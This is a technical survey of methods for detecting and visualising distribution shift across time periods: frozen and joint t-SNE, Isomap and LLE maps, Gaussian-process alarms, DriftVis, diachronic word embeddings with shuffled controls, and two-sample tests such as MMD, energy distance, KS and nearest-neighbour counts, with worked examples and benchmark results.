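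The map also helped the team find suspicious papers. Papers that PubMed marked as retracted were concentrated in a few areas, especially research on cancer drugs and microRNA. In one small region, 45 of 422 papers had been retracted. The team examined 25 of the others and found similar titles, structure and figures, which are common signs of paper mills (organisations that sell fraudulent papers). After the team finished the analysis, the Retraction Watch database became public. It listed 3,572 more retracted papers on the map, mostly in the same areas. Because the team hadn't used these retractions to find the pattern, they support it more strongly than a check against the original data would.

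*Vulnerability Clustering and other Machine Learning Applications of Semantic Vulnerability Embeddings* (Stehr and Kim, 2023) maps descriptions of about 150,000 software vulnerabilities published since 1999 and shows how the space evolved over the years. Stehr and Kim write that the reader can easily see its structure changing and clusters emerging, morphing and sometimes disappearing. They did not test this, and they left the measurement of drift to future work. A cluster can seem to emerge simply because more vulnerabilities were published and every part of the map received more dots. Their yearly counts for individual clusters are more informative. One cluster of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, which let attackers insert code into web pages, seemed to have died out. The analyst would need to divide each count by the year's total to rule out a general rise or fall.

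Adding another year to a joint map also means fitting it again, which can move every dot, including those for papers that have not changed. When González-Márquez and colleagues added papers from 2022 and 2023 to their interactive website, they computed a separate map for it, and they plan to update it with each annual release of PubMed.

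## Placing a new period on an existing map

With a frozen map, the analyst fits the map once to the earlier period and then places later items on it without moving the old dots. This avoids refitting a joint map whenever new data arrive. Change should show up as dots in unusual places, or as clusters that gain dots faster than others. However, placement methods describe a new item only by its relation to old ones, so an item unlike anything in the earlier period can land among items it does not resemble.

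### Why new items have no position

PCA produces a formula that gives any item a position, but Isomap, LLE and t-SNE produce only a pair of coordinates for each item in the fit. In Isomap and LLE, the coordinates are entries in the eigenvectors of a matrix with one row per item, and a new item has no row. t-SNE adjusts the coordinates directly until its objective function stops falling, without producing a formula that computes them from the original data.

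Running the method on the new items alone does not place them on the existing map. *Online t-SNE for single-cell RNA-seq* (2024) describes a test with 1,000 artificial items in ten clusters, 700 of them old and 300 new. Ordinary t-SNE maps of the new items did not line up with the map of the old ones, whether t-SNE started from random positions or from PCA.

### Isomap: distances to landmarks

De Silva and Tenenbaum developed landmark Isomap to save computation, but it also places new items. It runs classical MDS on the path lengths between a few chosen items, the landmarks, and then locates every other item from its path lengths to them. They compare this to the Global Positioning System. On a plane, distances to three landmarks that are not in a line are enough to fix a position. The new item's coordinate on axis k is

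yₖ = ½ Σᵢ (zᵢₖ / λₖ)(mᵢ − gᵢ²),

where zᵢₖ is the coordinate of landmark i on that axis, λₖ is the eigenvalue, gᵢ is the path length from the new item to landmark i, and mᵢ is the average squared path length from landmark i to all the landmarks. On a 2,000-point Swiss roll, maps made with 20, 10 and even 4 landmarks closely matched the ordinary Isomap map. Three landmarks that lay almost in a line gave a distorted one.

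Streaming Isomap, which Schoeneman, Mahapatra and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Error Metrics for Learning Reliable Manifolds from Streaming Data*, uses every item in an initial batch as a reference point. It finds the new item's k nearest neighbours in the batch and takes the shortest route through any of them:

gᵢ = minⱼ {d(x, xⱼ) + G(j, i)},

where G(j, i) is the path length between old items j and i, which the software has already computed. It then finds the position by least squares.

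The method assumes that the batch is large enough that adding more data of the same kind would hardly change the map. To test this, Schoeneman and colleagues combined one fixed set of items with two different random samples, ran Isomap on each combination, and measured how much the positions of the fixed items differed between the two maps. For handwritten digits and photographs, the difference levelled off once the random samples reached about 2,000 to 2,500 items. The test can't show how well the map will work for data of a different kind.

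### LLE and t-SNE: positions from neighbours

LLE extends naturally to new items. *Locally Linear Image Structural Embedding for Image Structure Manifold Learning* (2019) describes a procedure that finds a new item's k nearest neighbours among the old items and computes the weights, summing to one, that best reconstruct the new item from them. The new item's position on the map is the sum of its neighbours' map positions, multiplied by the same weights.

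t-SNE has several extensions. Parametric t-SNE trains a neural network to turn an item into two coordinates, using t-SNE's cost as the training objective, so the network can also place later items. Senanayake, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self Organizing Nebulous Growths for Robust and Incremental Data Visualization*, found that its maps were not as good as those of ordinary t-SNE on their datasets. A network can also learn to copy a finished map. *A New Approach to Large Multiomics Data Integration* did this with chemical images of a mouse brain containing a tumour. The researchers trained networks on the t-SNE map of one tissue section and used them to place data from 29 others, at about 1.5 seconds per section. The same anatomical features received the same colours throughout. But these were neighbouring slices of similar tissue, so the result does not show how the networks would treat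 something new.

Kernel t-SNE also copies an existing map, using the formula

y(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ) / Σₗ k(x, xₗ),

where k is a similarity that falls with distance. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding with Gaussian and Student-t Distributions* (2020) explains that least squares supplies the coefficients αⱼ, chosen so that the old items land as close as possible to their existing dots. Senanayake and colleagues point out that these coefficients do not adjust to later data, so the method may not suit data unlike the original.

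The most direct way to extend a t-SNE map is to keep every old dot fixed and use t-SNE to position only the new one. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025), which maps scientific texts, starts the new dot at the average position of its five nearest neighbours and then moves it to minimise the t-SNE loss.

*Index t-SNE* (2021) places a whole batch of new items at once. It adds a term to the loss function that attracts new items to similar items on the old map, while also positioning the new items relative to one another. Clusters kept their places in tests on artificial groups and on a citation network of cryptography papers. The method needs twice the computation and memory of t-SNE, and large differences in density remain a problem because the map expands as the dataset grows.

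### Why unfamiliar items land among familiar ones

Suppose the earlier period has three items in a plane: A at (1, 0), B at (−1, 1) and C at (0, −2). On the map, A is at (0, 0), B at (10, 0) and C at (0, 10). A later item, P, lies at the origin of the plane, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from A, B and C. Another later item, Q, is the same as P except for a value of 10 on a third axis, where all the earlier items are zero. Its squared distances are 101, 102 and 104. Q's distance from each earlier item is more than three times the largest distance between any two earlier items.

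| How the weights are set | Weights of A, B, C for P | Weights of A, B, C for Q | Position of P | Position of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLE reconstruction | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | (4.0, 2.0) | (4.0, 2.0) |
| t-SNE probabilities, with 2σ² = 1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | (2.6, 0.4) | (2.6, 0.4) |
| Inverse squared distance | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | (2.9, 1.4) | (3.3, 3.3) |

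The weights in every row sum to one, however far away the item is. The t-SNE probabilities are the same in each row because adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change them. With inverse distances, the weights become nearly equal as the item moves away, so it is placed closer to the middle of the map. These rules cannot show that an item resembles none of A, B and C.

For t-SNE, the table gives the weighted average of the neighbours' positions. *Approximated and User Steerable tSNE for Progressive Visual Analytics* (2015) uses such an average as a new dot's starting point. The later movement does not correct Q's position if the software uses only the new item's own probabilities, because the same forces then act on P and Q. Software that also averages in the old items' probabilities for Q, which are almost zero, weakens the pull on Q's dot but cannot remove it.

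Isomap behaves less predictably. Suppose five earlier items lie in a row at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each new item links to its three nearest neighbours. An item 10 units directly above the middle of the row lands on the middle dot. An item 10 units above the end at 2 lands at 6.1, well outside the row. Both are equally far from the earlier items, but only the second looks unusual on the map. LLE can also place an item outside the old map, because its weights can be negative, but only if the item lies beyond the edge of the sheet and not above it.

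A frozen map can make a new group look like growth in an old one. If a new disease appears in a collection of papers, for example, the papers about it may appear as extra dots in an existing cluster of respiratory research. A change in the relative sizes of familiar groups is easier to see, because each new item lands near its own group and the analyst can count the dots. A uniform shift in the data shows up if it runs along directions in which the earlier data vary, but not if it is at right angles to them.

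Evidence that a new item is unfamiliar exists before the software normalises the weights. P is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour and Q is 10.05 units from its own. LLE's reconstruction error is 0 for P and 100 for Q. An analyst can hold back some earlier items from the fit, place them on the map, and check whether later items have larger distances or errors than the held-back items did.

Not every measure of fit is suitable. *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely-moving fruit flies* (2013) placed the movements of female flies on a t-SNE map fitted to males, and concluded that the map worked for both sexes because the median cost of placing a movement differed by only 1% (5.08 and 5.12 bits). This is reasonable evidence that the females' movements had similar patterns of neighbours. But t-SNE's cost compares normalised probabilities, so a cost based on the new item's own probabilities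 would be the same for P and Q.

### Making room for unfamiliar items

Boytsov, Fouquet and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Exploring Dynamic High-Dimensional Datasets with LION-tSNE*, reserve empty parts of the map for outliers. Their method finds the old items within a fixed radius of the new one in the original space. If there are at least two, it averages their map positions using inverse-distance weights. If there are none, it puts the new dot in an empty square of the map, far enough from every old dot to look isolated. If there is exactly one and that neighbour is an outlier, it puts the new dot beside it. Otherwise, it treats the new item as an outlier.

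The choice of empty square is arbitrary, so an outlier's distance from the islands has no meaning. The share of items that are outliers is still informative. If 1% of held-back earlier items land in empty squares and 15% of later items do, the later period contains many items unlike those in the earlier one.

SONG, a method by Senanayake and colleagues, lets the map grow instead. It represents the data by a network of reference points, each with a place on the map, and adds more where the existing ones describe the data poorly. The researchers added data unlike the original and scored how well the clusters on the map matched the known classes. SONG scored about 50% higher than parametric t-SNE on handwritten digits and 15% higher on pictures of clothing. The old dots can move as training continues.

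### Gaussian-process Isomap and its alarm

Mahapatra and Chandola (2024), in *Learning manifolds from non-stationary streams*, showed how streaming Isomap fails when the data change. They fitted it to a patch of points on a Swiss roll and then added points spread evenly over a wider area. The method misplaced the points far from the original patch. They then fitted a version made for data with several groups to three patches and added points from a fourth, which it also misplaced.

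Their remedy uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to known inputs and attaches a variance to the prediction. The similarity falls as the path length along the neighbour graph grows. The predicted position is

E[y] = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹Y,

and the variance is

var[y] = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k + σₙ².

Here k is the list of similarities between the new item and each old item, K is the matrix of similarities among the old items, Y holds their map coordinates, σₙ² is the noise variance, and k(x, x) = 1.

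With a single old item and σₙ² = 0.1, the variance is 0.19 if the new item's similarity to it is 1, 0.87 if it is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0. Unlike the weights of LLE or t-SNE, these similarities do not have to sum to one, so they can all fall to zero, where the variance is at its maximum.

Mahapatra and Chandola proved that the Gaussian process gives the same positions as streaming Isomap, up to shifting and rescaling. The proof uses an approximation that holds when path lengths are short compared with the similarity's length scale. The approximation fails for a very distant item, and its predicted position shrinks towards zero, which is the centre of the group's map. A dot in the middle of a group can therefore be the item least like the existing data.

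If the variance for an item is below a threshold, the software places the item on the map of the group that gives the lowest variance. Otherwise it sets the item aside, and once it has set aside enough items, it fits the map again with them included. In a repeat of the Swiss-roll test, the variance rose sharply as the fourth patch arrived, and the method mapped all four patches correctly.

They also tested the method on 13,910 readings from 16 chemical sensors exposed to different gases. They fitted the model to readings from four gases, then gave it new readings from those four, followed by readings from a fifth. The running average of the variance rose clearly when the fifth gas appeared. The two-dimensional map did not show the gases as separate clusters, so an analyst who relied on it could have missed the change. In another test, which used 39,242 records of people lifting dumbbells,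 they fitted the model to four common mistakes and then introduced the correct technique, and the variance rose again.

These are sudden arrivals of a whole new class, the easiest change for this kind of alarm to detect. If a familiar gas became more common, the variance would stay low because each reading would still be close to old ones. The threshold also ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 across the three datasets, values the researchers describe as optimal, but someone monitoring real data does not know in advance which change to tune for. A practical alternative is to set the threshold from held-back earlier items, for example at a level that only 1% of them exceed.

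### DriftVis: letting the old map move a little

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, chose a compromise between a frozen map and a joint fit. Their system, DriftVis, fits t-SNE again as new items arrive but restricts how far the old dots can move. It minimises

λ · KL(P‖Q) + φ · KL(P_c‖Q_c) + (1 − λ − φ) · KL(P_s‖Q_s).

The λ term is the t-SNE cost for all items, old and new. The φ term preserves the shape of each group by keeping the old items' similarities to the group centres. The remaining term holds the old dots in place by anchoring as many as 500 of them to their previous positions.

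Before drawing the map, DriftVis sorts the items into groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. It then shrinks the distances within each group. Some of the separation between groups on the map therefore comes from the grouping step, so a clear gap on a DriftVis map is even weaker evidence of separation in the data than a gap on an ordinary t-SNE map.

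The system also gives the analyst a "drift degree" and a density-difference view. The drift degree uses a statistic called energy distance to measure how far new data differ from the training data in the original space. It compares new items only with training items in the same group, because comparing one month of weather with a whole year, for example, would raise a false alarm. The density-difference view divides the map into a grid and colours each cell red if it contains a larger share of the latest items than of a chosen earlier batch, and blue if it contains a smaller share. Unlike the Gaussian-process variance, this view can show a change in the proportions of familiar kinds of data.

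In a case study of 18,159 daily weather records from a US air force base, the researchers trained a model to predict rain using data from the summer of 1949, and a meteorologist monitored the following days. The drift degree reached 0.2 by 15 September, and the new dots lay at the cooler edge of the summer group. New groups appeared in autumn and winter. These differences in distribution were real, but they arose because the earlier period was a single summer. After about 14 months, the drift degree stayed below 0.1 for the rest of 1950 and the next year. One alarm, in April 1950, was false because the mixture model had put some days in the wrong group.

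The other case study used 7,926 papers published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference between 2000 and 2019. Yang and colleagues reduced each paper to ten numbers based on its words, then trained a classifier on the papers from 2000 to 2003 to predict a paper's topic.

| Papers examined | Drift degree | What the map showed | Accuracy before and after updating the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
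| 2004–2007 | 0.15 in 2007 | Three new groups, including convex optimisation and topic models | 0.73, 0.75 |
| 2012–2015 | 0.14 in 2015 | No new group, but three denser regions within an old one | 0.58, 0.74 |
| 2016–2019 | Up to 0.18 | Four new groups, all on deep learning | 0.59, 0.73 |

For the years to 2015, the ordinary map showed no new island or stray dots, but the density-difference view showed that three regions had become denser. Their papers concerned deep neural networks, variational inference (a way of approximating probability distributions) and tensors. The researcher using the system already knew that deep learning had taken off in those years, so this result is weak evidence that the view can reveal unknown changes. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the data had changed in ways that mattered to the classifier. But the case studies didn't include a classifier updated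 on the same dates without the map, so they don't show how much the map contributed to the gain.

Yang and colleagues also tested the drift degree on artificial data with 99 changes in each stream. When the changes affected the mean, it detected an average of 97.9 of them, compared with 75.5 for the best competing methods. When the changes affected the variance, it detected 77.5, slightly more than the best competitor's 75.7. DriftVis uses only the items, not their labels, so it can't detect a change in P(Y | X).

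### Words that move across a modern map

Maps of word meaning are a special case because the same words occur in every period. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained encoders on texts from each decade of the past two centuries, mostly from Google Books, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. Each decade's vectors had an arbitrary orientation, so they used Procrustes analysis to rotate them into line with the next decade's.

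They then drew a separate map for each word of interest:

1. Collect the word's nearest neighbours from every decade.
2. Run t-SNE on the modern vectors of all these words.
3. For each earlier decade, hold every other dot fixed and find a position for the word of interest alone, starting from the average position of its nearest neighbours in that decade.

On the resulting maps, "gay" moves from words meaning cheerful to words about homosexuality, "broadcast" from sowing seeds to transmitting signals, and "awful" from "full of awe" to "terrible".

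The maps are easy to read because only one word moves. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since "in reality all words are moving". Holding the other words fixed can assign a change to the wrong word. According to their list of attested shifts, "nice" moved away from "refined" and "dainty" towards "pleasant" and "lovely" from about 1890. If "dainty" kept its meaning, a map of "dainty" would still show "nice" in its modern place, near "pleasant". The dot for "dainty" in 1850 would be placed closer to "nice", because the two words were then close neighbours, and the map would show "dainty" moving away from "pleasant". Words that have fallen out of use are also missing, since they have no modern vectors to map.

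The maps always show some movement, because vectors trained on different texts differ even when meanings do not. Hamilton and colleagues therefore tested the vectors directly, checking whether the similarity between pairs of words changed in line with documented shifts in meaning. With the word2vec encoder and the largest English collection, all the pairs moved in the expected direction, and 88.9% of the movements were statistically significant. On a smaller collection balanced by genre, the figures were 87.5% and 50%.

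Finding unknown changes was harder. Of the ten words whose word2vec vectors moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s, the researchers judged seven to be genuine changes of meaning. Only four of the top ten were genuine when the vectors were made by singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses a table of word co-occurrences. Some of the other words on the two lists, such as "special" and "romance", seemed to shift because of advertisements on the covers of novels. A map would show these words moving from an old position to a new one, just as it would for "gay", whose meaning did change.

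### The control with shuffled decades

Hamilton and colleagues also proposed two laws. Under the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly, at a rate proportional to frequency raised to a power between −1.24 and −0.30. Under the law of innovation, words with more meanings change faster than equally frequent words with fewer meanings. Both laws depend on measuring change as the cosine distance between a word's vectors in successive decades.

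Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether the same patterns appear when meanings cannot have changed. They took 10 million five-word sequences from English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. They made a control collection by shuffling the sequences among the decades, so every "decade" contained text from the whole century.

| What they measured, using SVD vectors | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
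|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variance in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Variance explained by frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |

Most of the apparent law of conformity comes from the measurement. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the expected cosine distance between two independent samples of a word's vector, each scaled to length 1, equals the sum of the variances of its coordinates. If each of 300 coordinates has a variance of 0.0005, the word appears to move by 0.15 without changing its meaning. Rare words have noisier vectors, so they seem to change more. In another control, they drew 30 samples from the fiction of 1999 alone, and the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.793.

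The effect of having several meanings came largely from word frequency. A third proposed law, that words typical of their category change less, held only in a much weaker form. However, the average change was larger in the real decades than in the shuffled ones, so the vectors reflect some real change in meaning.

Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They thought SVD made frequent words look artificially stable, so they based their laws on word2vec vectors, starting each decade's training from the previous decade's result. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for word2vec in the single-year control, but their main comparison between real and shuffled decades uses SVD. The 2018 survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* describes the debate over the laws as still open.

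The shuffled collection would also be a good control for the word maps. An analyst could train vectors on each shuffled decade and use each set to place "gay" on the same modern map. Those dots would scatter only because of noise, so a path through the real decades would be evidence of change only if it went well beyond that scatter.

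## Testing whether the distribution has changed

Shuffling the decades showed how far word vectors move when meanings cannot have changed. Two-sample tests apply the same idea to any two sets of data. The analyst computes a test statistic that grows as the earlier and later periods become less alike, then works out how large it would get by chance if both periods came from the same distribution.

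Label shuffling answers this without a formula for the chance variation. The analyst pools the items, deals out the labels "earlier" and "later" again at random, keeping the number of each, and recomputes the statistic. If b of B shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

If the distribution has not changed, the real labels are equivalent to a random labelling. A p-value of 0.05 or less, which most analysts call significant, therefore occurs at most 5% of the time.

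### A classifier that guesses the period

The easiest test to interpret is a domain classifier, a model trained to tell the two periods apart. The analyst trains it on half the items from each period and tests it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, any classifier's expected accuracy on n unseen items, half from each period, is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 1,000 items the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

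If the later period has far fewer items, a classifier can be right most of the time by always guessing "earlier". The AUC avoids this problem because it is 0.5 for a classifier that only guesses, whatever the proportions. It also measures how much the two periods differ, up to 1 when the classifier separates them completely.

The result depends on the kind of classifier. One that can only draw a straight boundary will miss the change if the later data have spread out around the same centre. Training also uses up half the data, which weakens the test when there are few items.

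### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities and needs no training. For m earlier items x and n later items y, the squared MMD is

MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m² − m) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n² − n) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn),

where the first two sums leave out each item's similarity to itself. The similarity is usually k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ). If the periods have the same distribution, items are as similar across periods as within them, and the result is close to zero. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) follows a common rule and sets σ to the median distance between items. If σ is much too small, almost no two items count as similar, and if it is much too large, the test detects little except a change in the average.

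Energy distance, which DriftVis uses for its drift degree, needs no σ. *Persistent Convolution* (2026) gives the formula

E = (2/mn) Σ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ − (1/m²) Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − (1/n²) Σ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖,

and the test statistic T = E · mn/(m + n). This is the MMD calculation with −‖x − y‖ as the similarity, except that it includes each item's zero distance to itself.

Suppose the earlier items are at 0 and 1 on a line and the later ones at 2 and 3. The average distance is 2 between the periods and 0.5 within each, so E = 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, and T is also 3. There are six ways to label two of the four items "earlier". Two of them give T = 3 and the other four give T = 1, so even perfect separation has a p-value of 1/3. With ten items per period there are 184,756 labellings, so the p-value can be tiny.

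Both statistics average over all pairs, so they can detect changes too small to affect any item's neighbours. In the 50-coordinate example, where a joint map did not show a shift of 0.2 in every coordinate, T would be about 110, compared with about 10 if nothing had changed.

*CondRelBench* (2026) uses MMD with label shuffling to compare representations of texts from PubMed, Reddit and a synthetic source. After correction for three tests, all three pairs of sources have the same p-value, 0.002997. That is three times 1/1,001, the smallest value that 1,000 shuffles allow. The sources clearly differ, but the equal p-values do not mean that they differ equally.

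### One coordinate at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one coordinate at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two periods' cumulative distributions,

Z = maxᵥ |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|,

where F₁(v) and F₂(v) are the shares of earlier and later items with a value of at most v. With 768 coordinates and no change, about 38 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction therefore reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/768. With 1,000 items per period, this raises the gap needed from 0.061 to 0.102, which a normally distributed coordinate reaches when it moves by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

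These tests show which coordinates changed, which is useful if the coordinates are measurements such as weight or pressure. But they miss changes in how coordinates relate to one another. If two coordinates that used to be independent start rising and falling together, the distribution of each can stay the same.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used artificial data in which the features kept their distribution and only their relation to a label changed. They included the label as an extra coordinate. MMD detected the change in all five families of data, while the coordinate-by-coordinate KS test missed it in two.

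They then tried the methods on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, adding artificial label changes of known size. The KS test flagged every block of data, changed or not, because some columns behaved like row identifiers, whose values differ between any two blocks. An analyst should remove identifiers and dates before any test. A fast approximation of MMD, with its alarm threshold set on blocks from before the change, detected 80.4% of the strongly changed blocks and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. That false-alarm rate is probably slightly too low, because some of those other blocks were also used to set the threshold. When fewer than 0.6% of the labels changed, the method could no longer reliably distinguish changed blocks from unchanged ones.

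### Counting neighbours

A joint map invites the viewer to judge whether dots of one colour have neighbours of the same colour. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, turn that judgement into a test on the original representations. They pool the items, find each earlier item's k nearest neighbours and count how many are also earlier. If nothing has changed, the expected count is

k · n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1),

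where n₁ is the number of earlier items and n the total. With 1,000 items in each period and k = 30, that is about 14,990 of 30,000 neighbours.

An older version of the test counts, for each item in both periods, how many of its neighbours come from the same period as the item. Zakharov and colleagues compared both versions against MMD and other tests on normally distributed data with up to 2,500 coordinates and 250 items per period. When the mean changed, MMD and a classical test of averages did best. When the later data were more spread out, the new test did best, followed by MMD, and the older neighbour test almost never detected the change.

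The older test fails because the nearest neighbours of items in both periods come from the tighter period. With equal numbers of items, half the neighbours therefore come from the same period as the item, as expected by chance. If the earlier period is tighter, counting these matches for its items alone gives twice the expected number. If the later period is tighter, that count falls towards zero, so an analyst should count each period separately and look for departures in both directions.

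Zakharov and colleagues also compared abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, using representations from a text encoder. The false-alarm rate could differ from the intended 5% when they calculated p-values with a formula for large samples, but it stayed close to that level when they shuffled the labels instead.

### An early benchmark: Failing Loudly

The standard comparison of such tests is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They used two image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and altered part of each to stand for later data. The alterations included random noise, rotation and zooming, changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images from one class. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The researchers tested samples of 10 to 10,000 altered images at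 the 5% level, repeated the experiments on five random splits and counted how often each method detected the shift.

Before testing, they usually condensed each image into fewer numbers. Their methods included PCA with 32 components, an untrained neural network with 32 outputs, and a classifier trained on the earlier images, which outputs a probability for each of the ten classes. The table gives the share of shifts that each combination detected.

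| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS on each coordinate | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 32 principal components, KS on each | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Classifier's ten probabilities, KS on each | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | Not run |
| Untrained network, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not run |
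| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The KS test applied to the classifier's probabilities performed best. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with a strict correction did about as well as MMD. The domain classifier performed badly with 100 images or fewer but caught up as the samples grew.

These averages include very slight changes, so a low detection rate does not always mean that a method failed. With 10,000 images, the best method detected the strongest noise every time and the weakest only 10% of the time. Removing images of one class, which resembles a change in the mix of groups, was also hard to detect. The best method detected it 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. With 1,000 images, the KS test on the classifier's probabilities detected 84% of the shifts when all the images had changed and 54% when only 10% had.

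Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark with three of the methods. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, so the main figures are reproducible.

### Sensitivity depends on the encoder and the measure

Research from 2025 and 2026 applies these tests to representations from larger models, and no test works best in every case. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tried to detect the switch to another. The shift was severe, lowering one classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%. In batches of 16 photographs, one method from the KS family detected it consistently, while a method based on the Hellinger distance seldom did. Larger batches generally helped, but a method's performance could change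 with the classifier or the collection.

A test can detect only changes that the encoder's representation captures. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares image encoders. CLIP was best at detecting a change to a different kind of image but weaker on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. DINOv2 was best at detecting new subjects but barely detected corruption. An analyst who used only DINOv2 could therefore fail to notice that a camera was deteriorating.

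For models that process computer code, *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) measured how well different signals separate shifted items from familiar ones. When the data shifted over time, the best signal was the distance between encoder representations, with an AUC of only 0.676. Another kind of shift substantially worsened the models' classifications, yet every detector for that task had an AUC below 0.59, so failing to detect a shift is not evidence that a model still works.

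Different measures can also give different sizes for the same change. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compares a measure based on the rank order of distances with one based on overall similarity. The first gave 2.4 times as much drift as the second for factual prompts, but only 1.4 times for instructions. Whether factual prompts drifted more could therefore depend on the measure. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), a study of changing meanings in scientific texts, warns that cosine distance alone can be insufficient for the same reason. The analyst should choose the encoder and the measure before seeing the results, or report every one tried.

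### Testing the dots on a map

An ordinary test on the coordinates of separate maps, rather than on the original representations, can't show whether the data have changed, because the coordinates can differ between runs on the same data. Suppose a t-SNE map of the earlier period has two clusters of equal size, at −10 and 10 on the horizontal axis. A second run on the same data rotates the map by 90 degrees, so both clusters now lie near 0 on that axis. The horizontal KS gap is 0.5, and with 1,000 points per map the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, although the data are identical.

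Even without a rotation, the dots on a map are not independent observations, because t-SNE moves each one in response to all the others. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) measures the effect of ignoring this dependence in a test of which of two maps represents the data more faithfully. When the test treated the points as independent, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases for local structure and 48% for global structure, instead of the intended 5%. When it allowed for the dependence, the rate stayed at or below 2%.

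Label shuffling works on a joint map if the time labels weren't used to make it. The analyst keeps the points where they are, shuffles their labels and recomputes a statistic, such as the energy distance between the two periods. The map doesn't need refitting, because it would have been the same whatever the labels were.

The labels can influence the analysis without the analyst noticing. Rescaling each period separately, removing batch effects by date or choosing the perplexity that best separates the periods would all invalidate the test. A frozen map always depends on the labels, because only the earlier items shaped it. To fix this, the analyst can hold back some earlier items when building the map, place them in the same way as the later ones and shuffle the labels between those two sets only.

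Shuffling also assumes that items are interchangeable if the distribution has not changed. Cells from one patient are not independent, and neither are successive readings from one sensor, so the analyst should shuffle whole patients or whole blocks of time instead.

A valid test on a map can detect only the differences that the map preserves. Rabanser and colleagues note that any method that reduces dimensions can hide a shift, because it gives many different inputs the same output. A significant result on a joint map shows that the visible pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. A non-significant result is only weak evidence that the distribution has not changed, and the conclusion should rest on the test of the original representations.

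For separate maps, the analyst must shuffle the labels first and then fit both maps again, every time. Two hundred shuffles require 400 maps. The statistic must also ignore rotations and rearranged islands. Roca, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *A Cross Entropy test allows quantitative statistical comparison of t-SNE and UMAP*, propose one that does. They compute each dot's share of the t-SNE cost,

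Hᵢ = −Σⱼ n·pᵢⱼ ln(n·qᵢⱼ),

and apply a KS test to the two maps' lists of these values, without refitting anything.

The controls were encouraging. Splitting one sample of mouse spleen cells gave p-values of 0.37 to 1, and comparing spleens from similar mice gave 0.20 to 0.64. Two t-SNE runs on the same lymph node cells gave 0.585, although their maps looked more different from each other than the maps of spleen and lymph node did. The test clearly separated spleen from lymph node. Across 200 comparisons between runs on one sample, false alarms were about as common as expected.

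But those 200 comparisons used the same cells each time, so they show that the test tolerates random starts but not that it handles differences between samples correctly. The KS formula also assumes that values are independent, while the values within one map depend on one another. And because the test uses only t-SNE's probabilities, it misses a uniform shift or spread, as the separate maps do.

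### A control made from random halves

To see what separate maps look like when nothing has changed, an analyst can split the earlier period's data into random halves and map each one. The same control works for a joint fit, by mapping both halves together in different colours, and for a frozen map, by fitting the map to one half and placing the other half on it.

*Resampling and averaging coordinates on data* (2024) shows why this control is necessary. It repeatedly subsamples collections of blood cells and mouse nerve tissue at random, maps each subsample and aligns the maps. After alignment, the t-SNE and UMAP maps still differed widely from one another, unlike those from PCA, Laplacian eigenmaps and Isomap.

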